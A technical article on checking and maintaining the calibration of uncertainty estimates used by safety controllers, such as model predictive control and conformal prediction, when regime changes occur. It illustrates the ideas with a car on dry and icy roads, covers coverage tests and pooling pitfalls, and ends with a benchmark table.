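# Calibration of uncertainty estimates under regime change in safety control

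## Uncertainty estimates, safety constraints and regime change

Safety control is the part of control engineering that keeps a machine within fixed limits while it works. For example, it keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead, a robot arm clear of the people around it, and an aircraft within the speeds and angles at which it can fly. A safety controller acts on predictions, which are wrong by varying amounts, so it also needs an uncertainty estimate, a statement of how wrong a prediction may be. Engineers build these estimates from past data. An estimate is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the frequencies of what then happens. It can lose calibration when tyres wear, roads freeze or a robot moves to another building, because a different process then generates the data. A lasting change of this kind, abrupt or gradual, is called a regime change. An estimate fitted before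 the change may be badly wrong afterwards while still looking as precise as before.

As an example, a car predicts every second what the gap to the car ahead will be one second later, and it must keep that gap above 2 m. The prediction errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m on a dry road and 0.4 m on ice. Since 90% of Gaussian errors lie within 1.645 standard deviations of zero, an interval of ±0.33 m around the prediction will contain the actual gap 90% of the time on a dry road. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and an outcome outside its interval is a miss. The coverage the engineer asked for, here 90%, is the nominal level, written 1 − α with α = 0.1. Sharpness is the narrowness of the intervals. If two estimates have equal coverage, the sharper one lets the car drive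 closer to the car ahead. When the road ices over, the coverage of the same ±0.33 m interval falls to about 59%.

### From prediction to action

Every second, a model predicts the next gap, the uncertainty estimate puts an interval around the prediction, and the controller searches for an action that keeps the whole interval above 2 m. If the predicted gap is 2.5 m, the lower end of the interval is 2.17 m and the car can continue, but at 2.2 m the lower end falls to 1.87 m and the car has to brake. A second later, a new measurement shows how wrong the prediction was.

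*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for a car and a pedestrian. A predictor gives one likely path for the pedestrian. The method then uses recorded walks to choose a radius such that the real path stays within that radius of the predicted one with probability 1 − α. The planner keeps the car away from the predicted path by at least the required separation plus the radius. This is an example of constraint tightening, which means planning against a stricter limit than the real one. The difference between the two limits, here the radius, is the margin.

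Many controllers run this loop as model predictive control (MPC), which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, trace to the chemical plants of the 1970s, where temperature limits had to hold and the processes were slow enough for the computers of the day to keep up. At each time step the controller measures the state of the system and computes the sequence of inputs that minimises a cost over the next N steps, subject to a model of the dynamics and to limits on states and inputs. It applies only the first input, discards the rest, and solves the problem again from a new measurement, so that each plan reflects the latest state. Robots now do this tens or hundreds of times a second. The notation in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) distinguishes the actual state at a given moment from the state that an earlier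 plan predicted for it. The uncertainty estimate describes the difference between them. If the estimate is so wide that no plan meets the constraints, the optimisation has no solution, and a simpler, more conservative fallback controller may have to take over.

No finite margin guards against every Gaussian error, because Gaussian errors have no largest value. A chance constraint is a limit that the controller may break with at most a stated probability. For the car it could read Pr(next gap > 2 m) ≥ 0.9. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, impose the stricter joint form

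Pr(x(t) ∈ X for all t = 1, …, N) ≥ 1 − α,

where x(t) is the state and X the set of permitted states. The two forms are far apart in practice. A car that runs an independent 10% risk every second gets through ten seconds without a violation only 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A designer who wants 90% over the ten seconds can allow 1% in each, because the chance of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the single chances. That rule is safe but wasteful when violations tend to come together, which is why Vogel and colleagues bound whole trajectories instead.

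MPC with chance constraints is called stochastic MPC. Robust MPC guards against the worst disturbance in a given set, which Vogel and colleagues consider overly cautious where large disturbances are rare and unsuitable where disturbances are unbounded. Whether violations are tolerable depends on how serious their consequences are. *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2023) argues for tolerating them in applications that are not safety-critical, such as heating in buildings and power systems. A car that broke its safety limit one second in ten would not be licensed, so real safety limits require a much smaller α and therefore much more data.

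### Four forms of estimate

Controllers receive uncertainty estimates as distributions, ensembles, uncertainty sets or ambiguity sets, and "correct" means something different for each.

A distribution assigns a probability to every range of outcomes. An example for the car is a Gaussian centred on the predicted gap with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The distribution is correct if outcomes fall into every range as often as stated, not only the 90% range. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the use of distributions in optimisation to Beale and Dantzig, who independently proposed in 1955 to choose the decision with the best expected result. They object that this approach assumes the distribution is known exactly, which it seldom is, and that the chosen decision can be sensitive to errors in the distribution.

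An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the spread of their predictions is used to measure uncertainty. Five models might predict gaps between 2.3 and 2.7 m. This spread has no stated probability, so it can't be judged right or wrong on its own. It is usually expected to be large where errors are large. If a multiple of the spread is chosen as the width of an interval, that interval is also expected to reach its nominal coverage.

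An uncertainty set is a set of values assumed to contain an unknown parameter, disturbance or future state. For example, a designer might assume that a car can brake at between 6 and 8 metres per second squared. A set for a fixed parameter is either correct or incorrect, depending on whether it contains the true value. For a quantity that varies from second to second, such as the gap between cars, designers often accept a set that contains it with probability 1 − α, and they test the set by its coverage, which is how often it contains the quantity. Kuhn and colleagues credit Soyster (1973) with the optimisation problem of choosing the decision that performs best under the worst value in such a set. The resulting decision can be very cautious because unlikely values count as much as likely ones.

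An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions assumed to contain the true one, and it is correct if it does. Designers usually build one by choosing a central distribution and including every distribution within some radius of it. The most common measure of distance in the control papers is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on a suitable average, probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In its quadratic version, the distance between two Gaussians with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations. An ambiguity set with radius 0.05 m around the dry-road Gaussian therefore includes centred Gaussians with standard deviations from 0.15 to 0.25 m, along with many distributions of other shapes. The icy distribution is 0.2 m away, so it lies outside the set.

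Older ambiguity sets admit all distributions that share certain moments, such as the mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share these moments, so the sets include implausible ones. If the set is instead defined by distance from a reference distribution, the designer can shrink it as data accumulate. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) centres the set on the empirical distribution of N independent recorded disturbances and picks the radius so that the true distribution lies inside with a prescribed confidence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) needs no samples from the true distribution, because an adaptive controller keeps the system close enough to a nominal one to certify the radius. The sampled version involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse: the confidence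 that the set contains the true distribution, say 95%, and the probability required by the chance constraint, say 90%, which the controller must satisfy under every distribution in the set.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into intervals with known coverage. It doesn't assume a Gaussian or any other particular distribution, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that the data are equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) notes that draws without replacement from a finite collection are too, even though each draw changes the odds for the next. The car's dry-road errors are exchangeable, but its errors on a drive that begins dry and ends on ice are not, because the large ones are more likely to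 come last.

The split version, the most widely used, has four steps:

1. Fit the prediction model on one part of the data and leave it alone from then on.
2. Run the model on held-out cases, the calibration data, and give each a score for how badly the prediction missed. For the car the score is the absolute error in metres.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors and a 90% target this is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest error.
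4. Put an interval with that error as its half-width around every new prediction.

On the dry road the 90th smallest of 99 errors will come out near 0.33 m, though no step used the Gaussian formula.

The method works because of a counting argument, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives informally. If the new error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It lies within the interval if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) states the general result that, leaving ties aside, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The same counting shows when there are too few data. With eight old errors and a 90% target, the required rank is nine,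 but there are only eight errors to choose from, so the half-width has to be infinite. A 99% target needs at least 99 old errors for the half-width to be finite.

The argument holds for a model of any quality, so a poor model's intervals also reach 90% coverage, but they are wider than a good model's. The choice of score matters more to a user. Plain absolute errors give every prediction the same half-width, whereas dividing each error by an estimate of its expected size gives wider intervals in harder situations.

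The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as test cases. An engineer has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one makes the intervals too narrow for as long as they are used. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With 99 errors and a 90% target, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, so roughly 6% of calibration sets give true coverage below 85%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation drops to about 0.01. An engineer with only 99 errors can use the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th to get true coverage of at least 90% for more than nine calibration sets in ten.

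Averaging over test cases can also hide poor coverage in particular conditions. Intervals that cover 95% of outcomes on straight road and 70% in bends reach 90% overall if a fifth of the driving is in bends. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) state in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* that their guarantee holds across planning problems drawn at random, but not for each problem separately. This is a serious limitation for a safety case, since dangerous situations are often rare.

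Control data also arrive in sequence, and successive errors tend to resemble each other even when the regime is constant. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that the standard method needs adapting for this reason. A common remedy is to treat a whole trajectory as one case and score it by its largest error. Vogel and colleagues do this after scaling the errors by their typical size at each step. Disturbances may then be correlated within a trajectory, as long as the trajectories are independent of one another.

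### Kinds of regime change

Machine-learning researchers call any change in the data-generating process concept drift, even a sudden one. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each change by the points where it starts and where it is complete. In an abrupt change, these points coincide, as when the car drives off a dry road onto a frozen bridge. Slow change can be gradual or incremental, and *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) defines both in the same way for numerical predictions. In gradual change, the old and new regimes alternate for a while, as when patches of ice on a dry road become more frequent with every kilometre. In incremental change, a single regime shifts continuously; for example, tyre wear might raise the standard deviation from 0.2 m to 0.25 m over a year. Regimes can also return, and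 *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example. For a car in December, errors from last winter may be better calibration data than errors from October.

Changes also differ in whether they affect the inputs to the prediction or how the outcome depends on them. In the car example, the inputs X are the current gap and the two speeds, and the outcome y is the gap one second later. When the car leaves town for the motorway, the distribution of X shifts toward higher speeds and larger gaps, but any given combination of them leads to the same range of outcomes as before. This is usually called covariate shift. Coverage may still fall if the model makes larger errors at high speed and the calibration data came mostly from town. Ice leaves the inputs as they were but changes how y depends on them, so the same gap and speeds now lead to a wider range of outcomes.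 A controller can detect a change in X from the inputs alone, but to detect a change in the dependence it usually needs outcomes, which the car gets every second.

The boundary between the two kinds of change depends on what the model measures. If the car has a road thermometer, part of the effect of ice becomes a change in the inputs. Many real changes involve both kinds at once.

The controller itself can also cause the regime change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of pedestrians, who cross differently in front of a car that accelerates hard than in front of a slow one. Pedestrian paths recorded under a cautious driving policy are therefore not exchangeable with those the car encounters under a less cautious one.

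## How calibration is checked

A single outcome can't show whether an estimate is calibrated, because even a well-calibrated 90% interval misses one outcome in ten. Every check therefore needs many predictions and their outcomes.

### The probability integral transform and the reliability diagram

For an estimate in the form of a distribution, the standard check uses the probability integral transform (PIT). This is the probability that the predicted distribution assigned to values at or below the actual outcome:

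p(t) = Fₜ(y(t)),

where Fₜ is the cumulative distribution function predicted for time t and y(t) is the outcome. If the car predicts a gap of 2.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and the gap turns out to be 2.3 m, the outcome lies one standard deviation below the prediction and the PIT value is 0.16. When every predicted distribution is the true one, the PIT values lie evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat apart from sampling noise.

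The shape of a histogram that isn't flat can suggest what is wrong with the forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) associates a hump in the middle with distributions that are too wide, a U shape with distributions that are too narrow, and a triangle with biased distributions. If the car keeps using its dry-road Gaussian on ice, the histogram becomes U-shaped, with 26% of the outcomes in each of the lowest and highest tenths and about 5% in each of the two middle tenths. For an ensemble, a histogram of the outcome's rank among the members' predictions serves the same purpose.

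The PIT values of one-step predictions from a correct model are also independent over time. For predictions k steps ahead, values fewer than k steps apart may be correlated even if the model is correct, so an engineer who checks the later steps of an MPC plan should expect some correlation.

A reliability diagram presents the same information cumulatively. For each probability level τ, the engineer counts how often the outcome fell at or below the predicted τ-quantile, and plots that frequency against τ. A calibrated estimate follows the diagonal. The dry-road Gaussian on ice crosses the diagonal at 50%, but outcomes fall below its 10% quantile 26% of the time and below its 90% quantile only 74% of the time. The average vertical distance from the diagonal is the probabilistic calibration error,

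PCE = average over τ of |observed frequency at τ − τ|,

which is about 0.10 here for the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.

A histogram can look flat even when the predicted distributions are wrong. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. On each day, the state of the weather, μ, is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the outcome is Gaussian around μ with variance 1. One forecaster knows μ and predicts the true distribution. Another ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution every day. A third picks at random among three wrong distributions, two with opposite biases and one too wide. All three forecasters produce histograms that look flat, the third because its errors nearly cancel.

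### Coverage and sharpness

The basic check for intervals is whether observed coverage matches the nominal level. In the same simulation, the informed forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes with an average width of 3.29, and those of the forecaster who ignores the weather covered 90.7% with an average width of 4.65. Both sets are calibrated, but a controller that used the second would keep margins 40% larger than necessary. An estimate that gives an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage but is useless to a driver. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

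Coverage at one level can also look right by luck. Gneiting and colleagues compared methods for making two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington, with 5,136 forecasts per method. A standard time-series model had the best coverage at the 90% level, where its intervals contained 90.4% of the observed speeds, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%.

Scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution, so that there is nothing to gain from exaggerating or hiding uncertainty. Here lower scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) warns that the literature uses both signs, although most recent work minimises. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is

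(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome lies outside the interval).

At 90% the factor 2/α is 20, so a 1 cm miss carries the same penalty as 20 cm of extra width. The expected values for the car are as follows.

| Road | Interval | Coverage | Interval score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | ±0.33 m | 90% | 0.83 |
| Dry | ±0.66 m | 99.9% | 1.32 |
| Ice | ±0.33 m | 59% | 2.51 |
| Ice | ±0.66 m | 90% | 1.65 |

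On each road the calibrated interval scores best, but the best score on ice is twice that on the dry road because the gap is harder to predict there. A rising score after a regime change may therefore reflect a harder task rather than a faulty estimate, so engineers should compare scores only between estimates tested on the same data.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for a whole distribution F:

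CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from F. The second form is easy to compute from samples or from an ensemble. The score has the units of the outcome, and for a prediction without any spread it is simply the absolute error.

A weakness of the CRPS for safety control is that it weighs all parts of the distribution, most of which lie far from the tail on which the safety constraint depends. In the car example, the dry-road Gaussian has an expected CRPS of 0.244 m on ice, only 8% worse than the correct Gaussian's 0.226 m, while its interval score is 52% worse.

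### Sampling error

Over T independent steps with true coverage c, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/T). For 100 steps at 90% coverage, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so observed coverage within two standard deviations, from 84% to 96%, is unsurprising. With 1,000 steps, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. If misses come in runs, each step provides less information and the standard deviation is larger than the formula gives.

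Checking calibration takes far more data when the nominal coverage is high. Over 100 steps, an estimate with 99% coverage has a 37% chance of no misses, and one with 97% coverage, which misses three times as often, still has a 5% chance.

The calibration data add a second source of variation, because the true coverage of a split conformal interval depends on which errors are in the calibration set. When the car calibrates on 99 errors, true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. About one calibration set in six gives true coverage of 87% or less, even when the engineer follows the procedure correctly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when scores can tie, the Beta distribution is still a lower bound on coverage.

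Smaller calibration sets make low true coverage much more likely. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, show that with 30 errors, true coverage has a 15% chance of falling below 85% and a 4% chance of falling below 80%. An engineer can also calculate how many calibration cases a required confidence demands. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which deals with predicting the set of states a system can reach, does this using the inverse of the Beta distribution. For the car, calibrating on 299 errors instead of 99 reduces the probability that true coverage is below 85% from 6% to under 1%.

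Coverage measured over a finite number of steps varies with both the calibration set and the test set. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats the noise from the test set as negligible only with about a million test cases or more. If the car calibrates on 99 errors and tests on 100 steps, each set contributes a standard deviation of 3 points, for a combined 4.2 points. An observed coverage of 82% is therefore still within two standard deviations of 90%.

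A regime change shifts this whole distribution. Ramos and colleagues distinguish a change in the test data, which maps each coverage value to a new one, from dependence among the calibration errors, which alters the Beta distribution itself. The car's switch to ice is a change in the test data. An interval with 87% coverage on the dry road has 55% on ice, and one with 93% has about 64%. Ramos and colleagues prove that average coverage differs from its reference value by at most the Wasserstein distance between the new distribution of coverage and the Beta distribution.

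### Testing the number and the clustering of misses

The two best-known tests come from banking. A bank's value-at-risk is the trading loss it expects to exceed with only a small probability, such as 1%, so a day with a larger loss is a miss. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, describes the rule that American regulators applied from January 1998. They counted misses over 250 trading days at 99% coverage. Up to four misses put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The multiplier that set the bank's capital requirement rose from three to four as the misses increased. The capital serves as a safety margin, and poor calibration makes it larger.

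Counting misses can fail to detect poor calibration. A bank whose true miss rate is 3% instead of 1% still has about a 13% chance of ending the year in the green zone.

Kupiec's test, from *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (Kupiec, 1995), turns the count into a significance test. With x misses in T steps and an observed miss rate π = x/T, the statistic is

LR = 2 [x ln(π/α) + (T − x) ln((1 − π)/(1 − α))].

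LR is zero when the observed miss rate is exactly α and grows as the two diverge. If the estimate is calibrated and misses are independent, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For 100 steps at the 90% level, any number of misses from 5 to 16 passes. On ice, the car has about 41 misses in 100 steps, which gives an LR of about 66.

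But the number of misses can be right while the estimate fails badly for part of the drive. Suppose the car's intervals widen with speed, so they are ±0.37 m on the dry road and ±0.33 m on ice, where people drive more slowly. Their coverage is 93.4% over 900 dry steps and 59% over the 100 icy steps that follow. The expected number of misses is 59 + 41 = 100 in 1,000 steps, and Kupiec's statistic is zero at that count.

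Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most of the literature checked only average coverage, even where the size of the errors clearly varied over time. Christoffersen's remedy compares the probability of a miss after a covered outcome, π₀₁, with the probability of a miss after another miss, π₁₁. If misses are independent, the two are equal. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, give the calculation. Let Tᵢⱼ be the number of times that state j follows state i, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a covered outcome. The log-likelihood is

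ln L = T₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + T₀₁ ln π₀₁ + T₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + T₁₁ ln π₁₁.

The engineer computes the log-likelihood once with the two observed miss rates and once with a single overall rate. Twice the difference is the test statistic, again with a threshold of 3.84. In the 1,000-step drive, the miss rate is about 21% after a miss and 9% after a covered outcome. The statistic is about 12, so the test rejects the estimate that passed Kupiec's test. Adding this statistic to Kupiec's gives a joint test of the number and independence of misses, with a threshold of 5.99.

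Christoffersen's test uses only the previous step, and Christoffersen and Pelletier point out that it may not detect clustering with a longer or looser pattern. They propose examining the time between misses instead. For a calibrated 90% interval, this time averages ten steps, and the chance of a miss does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. Clustering produces too many short waits and too many long ones. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found Christoffersen's original test inappropriate for data whose variability rises and falls periodically. They considered a regression-based test and a modified version of Christoffersen's.

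Passing these tests is weak evidence when misses are rare. Lopez simulated returns whose variance changed from day to day and tested several wrong models on 250 days at 99% coverage. One model took the quantile of the past 500 returns, much as split conformal prediction takes a quantile of past errors. Kupiec's test rejected it in 23% of 1,000 simulations and the joint test in 33%. All these tests also assume a sample size fixed in advance. A car that repeated them every second would raise too many false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs sequential tests.

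### How pooling hides failure

Christoffersen's test detected the problem on ice because the 100 icy steps were consecutive. If they were scattered over the drive in short patches, the misses would hardly cluster and both tests would pass. The failure would appear only if someone computed coverage separately for the icy steps.

Tuning can create such failures. Suppose the car spends half its time on each surface, and a designer looks for the narrowest average interval with 90% coverage overall. The resulting intervals cover 94% of outcomes on the dry road and 86% on ice, because errors are more concentrated on the dry road and each extra centimetre of width covers more outcomes there. The average interval is 2% narrower than it would be with 90% coverage on each surface, but more of the misses occur on ice, the more dangerous surface.

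An engineer would like conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage in every situation. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses the need to measure how far a method with correct average coverage falls short of this. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows that the shortfall is common. The study tested 14 foundation models, which are large models trained on many collections of time series, on 55 dataset configurations from fields such as energy, traffic and weather, without further training on those datasets. The nominal 80% intervals from one model, Sundial, covered only 40% of outcomes.

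Most of the models looked considerably better calibrated when errors were pooled across forecast steps. The study computed the calibration error both over all steps together and separately for each number of steps ahead. The separate errors were larger in 98% of the combinations of model and dataset, by 40% on average. For the model TiRex, the average error rose from 0.050 to 0.080. On a further measure, which groups forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile, its error was 0.116. An MPC planner uses predictions at every step of its plan, so wide intervals at one step can't make up for narrow ones at another.

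On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the model Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.008 because errors at different hours of the day cancelled out. At particular hours, its coverage was wrong by up to 38 percentage points. On pollution data, 27% of outcomes fell below the same model's 10% quantile when it predicted peaks.

Recalibration after training did not remove these patterns. One method in the study, isotonic recalibration, replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in calibration data. When fitted on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested on later ones, it reduced the pooled error by 37% but the error for separate steps by only 19%. When the calibration forecasts came from random times, the pooled error fell by 67%. Calibration that drifts over time would explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The method applies the same correction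 to every step, so it raises or lowers coverage at all of them together. The study includes a proof that no such correction can bring the average error for separate steps below half of the error that pooling had hidden.

It also constructs an example with two equally likely regimes, A and B, in which recalibration makes the measured error far worse. The model predicts a median of 0 in both regimes, but the outcome always lies below 0 in A and only rarely, say 2% of the time, in B. Pooled across regimes, 51% of outcomes lie below the predicted median, close to the ideal 50%. Grouping forecasts by their predicted median does not expose the error either, since the median is always the same.

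To bring the 51% down to 50%, recalibration has to use a lower quantile of each predicted distribution as the new median. The standard method moves the median to −1 in A and −0.5 in B. All outcomes in A still lie below the new median, and none in B do now. Pooled coverage is exactly 50%, but coverage in each regime is off by 50 points, the largest error possible at this level. Because the medians now differ between regimes, grouping separates them, and the grouped error rises from 0.01 to 0.5. Most of that error was there before, and checking the regimes separately would have shown it, since coverage was already 100% in A and 2% in B.

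### A reporting protocol

For an estimate that will set safety margins, an overall coverage figure needs at least four additions:

1. Coverage in each regime, with the number of steps and the average width. Misses on the dangerous side deserve their own figure. For the car these are gaps shorter than the interval allows, which should make up 5% of outcomes but make up about 21% on ice.
2. Coverage in the worst subgroup, such as bends at night, from a list fixed before the test. The worst of many subgroups looks bad by chance alone. Among 20 calibrated groups of 100 steps each, the lowest will typically show about 84%.
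3. Coverage in rolling windows over the whole drive, with the window length stated.
4. Coverage as a function of time since the regime change.

A shorter rolling window detects a large loss of coverage sooner but misses smaller losses. Coverage over a 100-step window drops below 84%, two standard deviations under the target, about 20 seconds after the car reaches the ice. Coverage over a 20-step window drops below its two-standard-deviation limit after about 9 seconds, but that limit is lower, at 77%.

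Measuring coverage as a function of time since the change requires many recorded changes, because each drive gives only one hit or miss for, say, the fifth second on ice. The engineer aligns the drives at the moment of change and averages across them. With 100 drives, the coverage estimate for each second has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points when coverage is near 59%. With fewer drives, the engineer can group neighbouring seconds into one bin.

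The extra work is useful when an estimate adapts. Suppose one estimate has 87% coverage for the first 100 seconds on ice, while another has 59% for the first ten seconds and 90% after that. Both average about 87%, but the second misses about four of the first ten outcomes, when the driver or controller has had the least time to slow down.

The regime labels should come from something other than the prediction errors, such as a road thermometer or simulator settings. If an engineer labels every stretch with large errors as "ice", coverage on ice will be low by construction. Labels taken from an alarm have a similar defect, since they start late and count the first icy seconds as dry road.

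## What a regime change does to an estimate fixed beforehand

Suppose an engineer sets the half-width of the car's interval at 0.33 m, which covers 90% of errors on the dry road, and never changes it. On ice the standard deviation of the errors doubles, so 0.33 m equals 0.82 standard deviations instead of 1.645. If the errors are Gaussian, coverage drops from 90% to 59% as soon as the car reaches the ice, and misses become about four times as frequent.

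Intervals with a higher nominal level lose fewer points, but their misses multiply by more.

| Coverage on dry road | Half-width (m) | Coverage on ice | Loss (points) | Misses multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.6% | 0.27 | 50.3% | 32.3 | 3 |
| 90.0% | 0.33 | 58.9% | 31.1 | 4 |
| 99.0% | 0.52 | 80.2% | 18.8 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.66 | 90.0% | 9.9 | 100 |

A designer who plans for one miss in a thousand steps gets one in ten on ice. This is the more serious failure for a safety case, even though the loss in percentage points is the smallest in the table.

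### The largest possible loss

No fixed interval could lose much more than 31 points between these two surfaces. The limit is the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let P be the distribution of errors on the dry road, Q the distribution on ice, and A the interval. The loss of coverage is P(A) − Q(A), so it can't exceed TV(P, Q). The worst set for the car contains every error that is more likely on the dry road than on ice. The two bell curves cross where

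x² = 2 ln(0.4/0.2) / (1/0.2² − 1/0.4²),

or x ≈ ±0.27 m. This is the interval in the first row of the table, and its loss of about 0.32 is the total-variation distance.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the limit holds for every calibration set, and therefore for the average over them, even though the half-width of a split conformal interval depends on the calibration data. More dry-road data doesn't reduce the loss. With a million errors, the engineer would know the 0.33 m more exactly, but coverage on ice would still be 59%. In *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) call the practical use of such limits in conformal prediction debatable, because the distance between two fixed distributions stays the same however much data is collected.

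They also show that when the prediction sets are intervals, the largest change in any interval's probability can replace the total-variation distance. This change is never larger than the total-variation distance and can be far smaller. If a software update made the car round its errors to whole centimetres, the total-variation distance between the old and new errors would be 1, its maximum, yet the coverage of any interval would change by at most about 2 percentage points. For the dry and icy roads, the two measures are equal because the set whose probability changes most is itself an interval.

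Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, treat the case where calibration errors come from several regimes. If the n calibration errors and the new one are independent, the loss is at most

(2/(n + 1)) × (sum of the distances between each old error's distribution and the new one's).

With 99 errors from the dry road, this bound is 0.64 on ice, twice the limit above, so it is loose when all the old data come from one regime. If 90 of the 99 errors came from ice and nine from the dry road, the loss would be at most about 6 points.

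An engineer can seldom calculate any of these limits in advance. Estimating the total-variation distance without knowing the densities is impractical, and a car that has never driven on ice has no errors from ice to estimate it from. Even whether coverage will rise or fall is uncertain. Barber and colleagues point out that it falls if the variance of the outcomes grows and rises if the variance shrinks. Margins calibrated on ice would cover 99.9% of outcomes on a dry road, but they would be twice as wide as necessary.

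### An engineering benchmark with three degrees of shift

Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much coverage real estimates lose. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets at a nominal coverage level of 95%. They separated old data from new in three ways. In the first, both came from the same distribution. Under soft shift, the new data were skewed towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped the old. Under hard shift, the old data contained little or nothing like the new.

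On five datasets, hard shift meant that the models had to extrapolate. They had to predict the strength of concrete older than 28 days, the heating load of buildings with more glazing than any in the old data, the output of a power plant in the hottest quarter of its operating hours, the resistance of yacht hulls at higher speeds, and the wear of a ship's gas-turbine compressor at higher speeds. On the other two, the old and new inputs overlapped, but their relation to the outcome changed. For one, the models predicted the remaining life of turbofan engines, some with a fault absent from the training data. For the other, they predicted the carbon monoxide level reported by a roadside sensor, with training data from before 1 December 2004 and test data from the winter that followed.

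The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. The worst subgroup is a band of a physical variable, such as the oldest concrete or the engines closest to failure. Width is expressed as a share of the outcome's full range.

| Method | Same distribution | Soft shift | Soft, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
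| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (network with random units switched off) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost (trees that predict a Gaussian) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
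| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal, on trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile trees | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 (answered cases only) | 0.36 |

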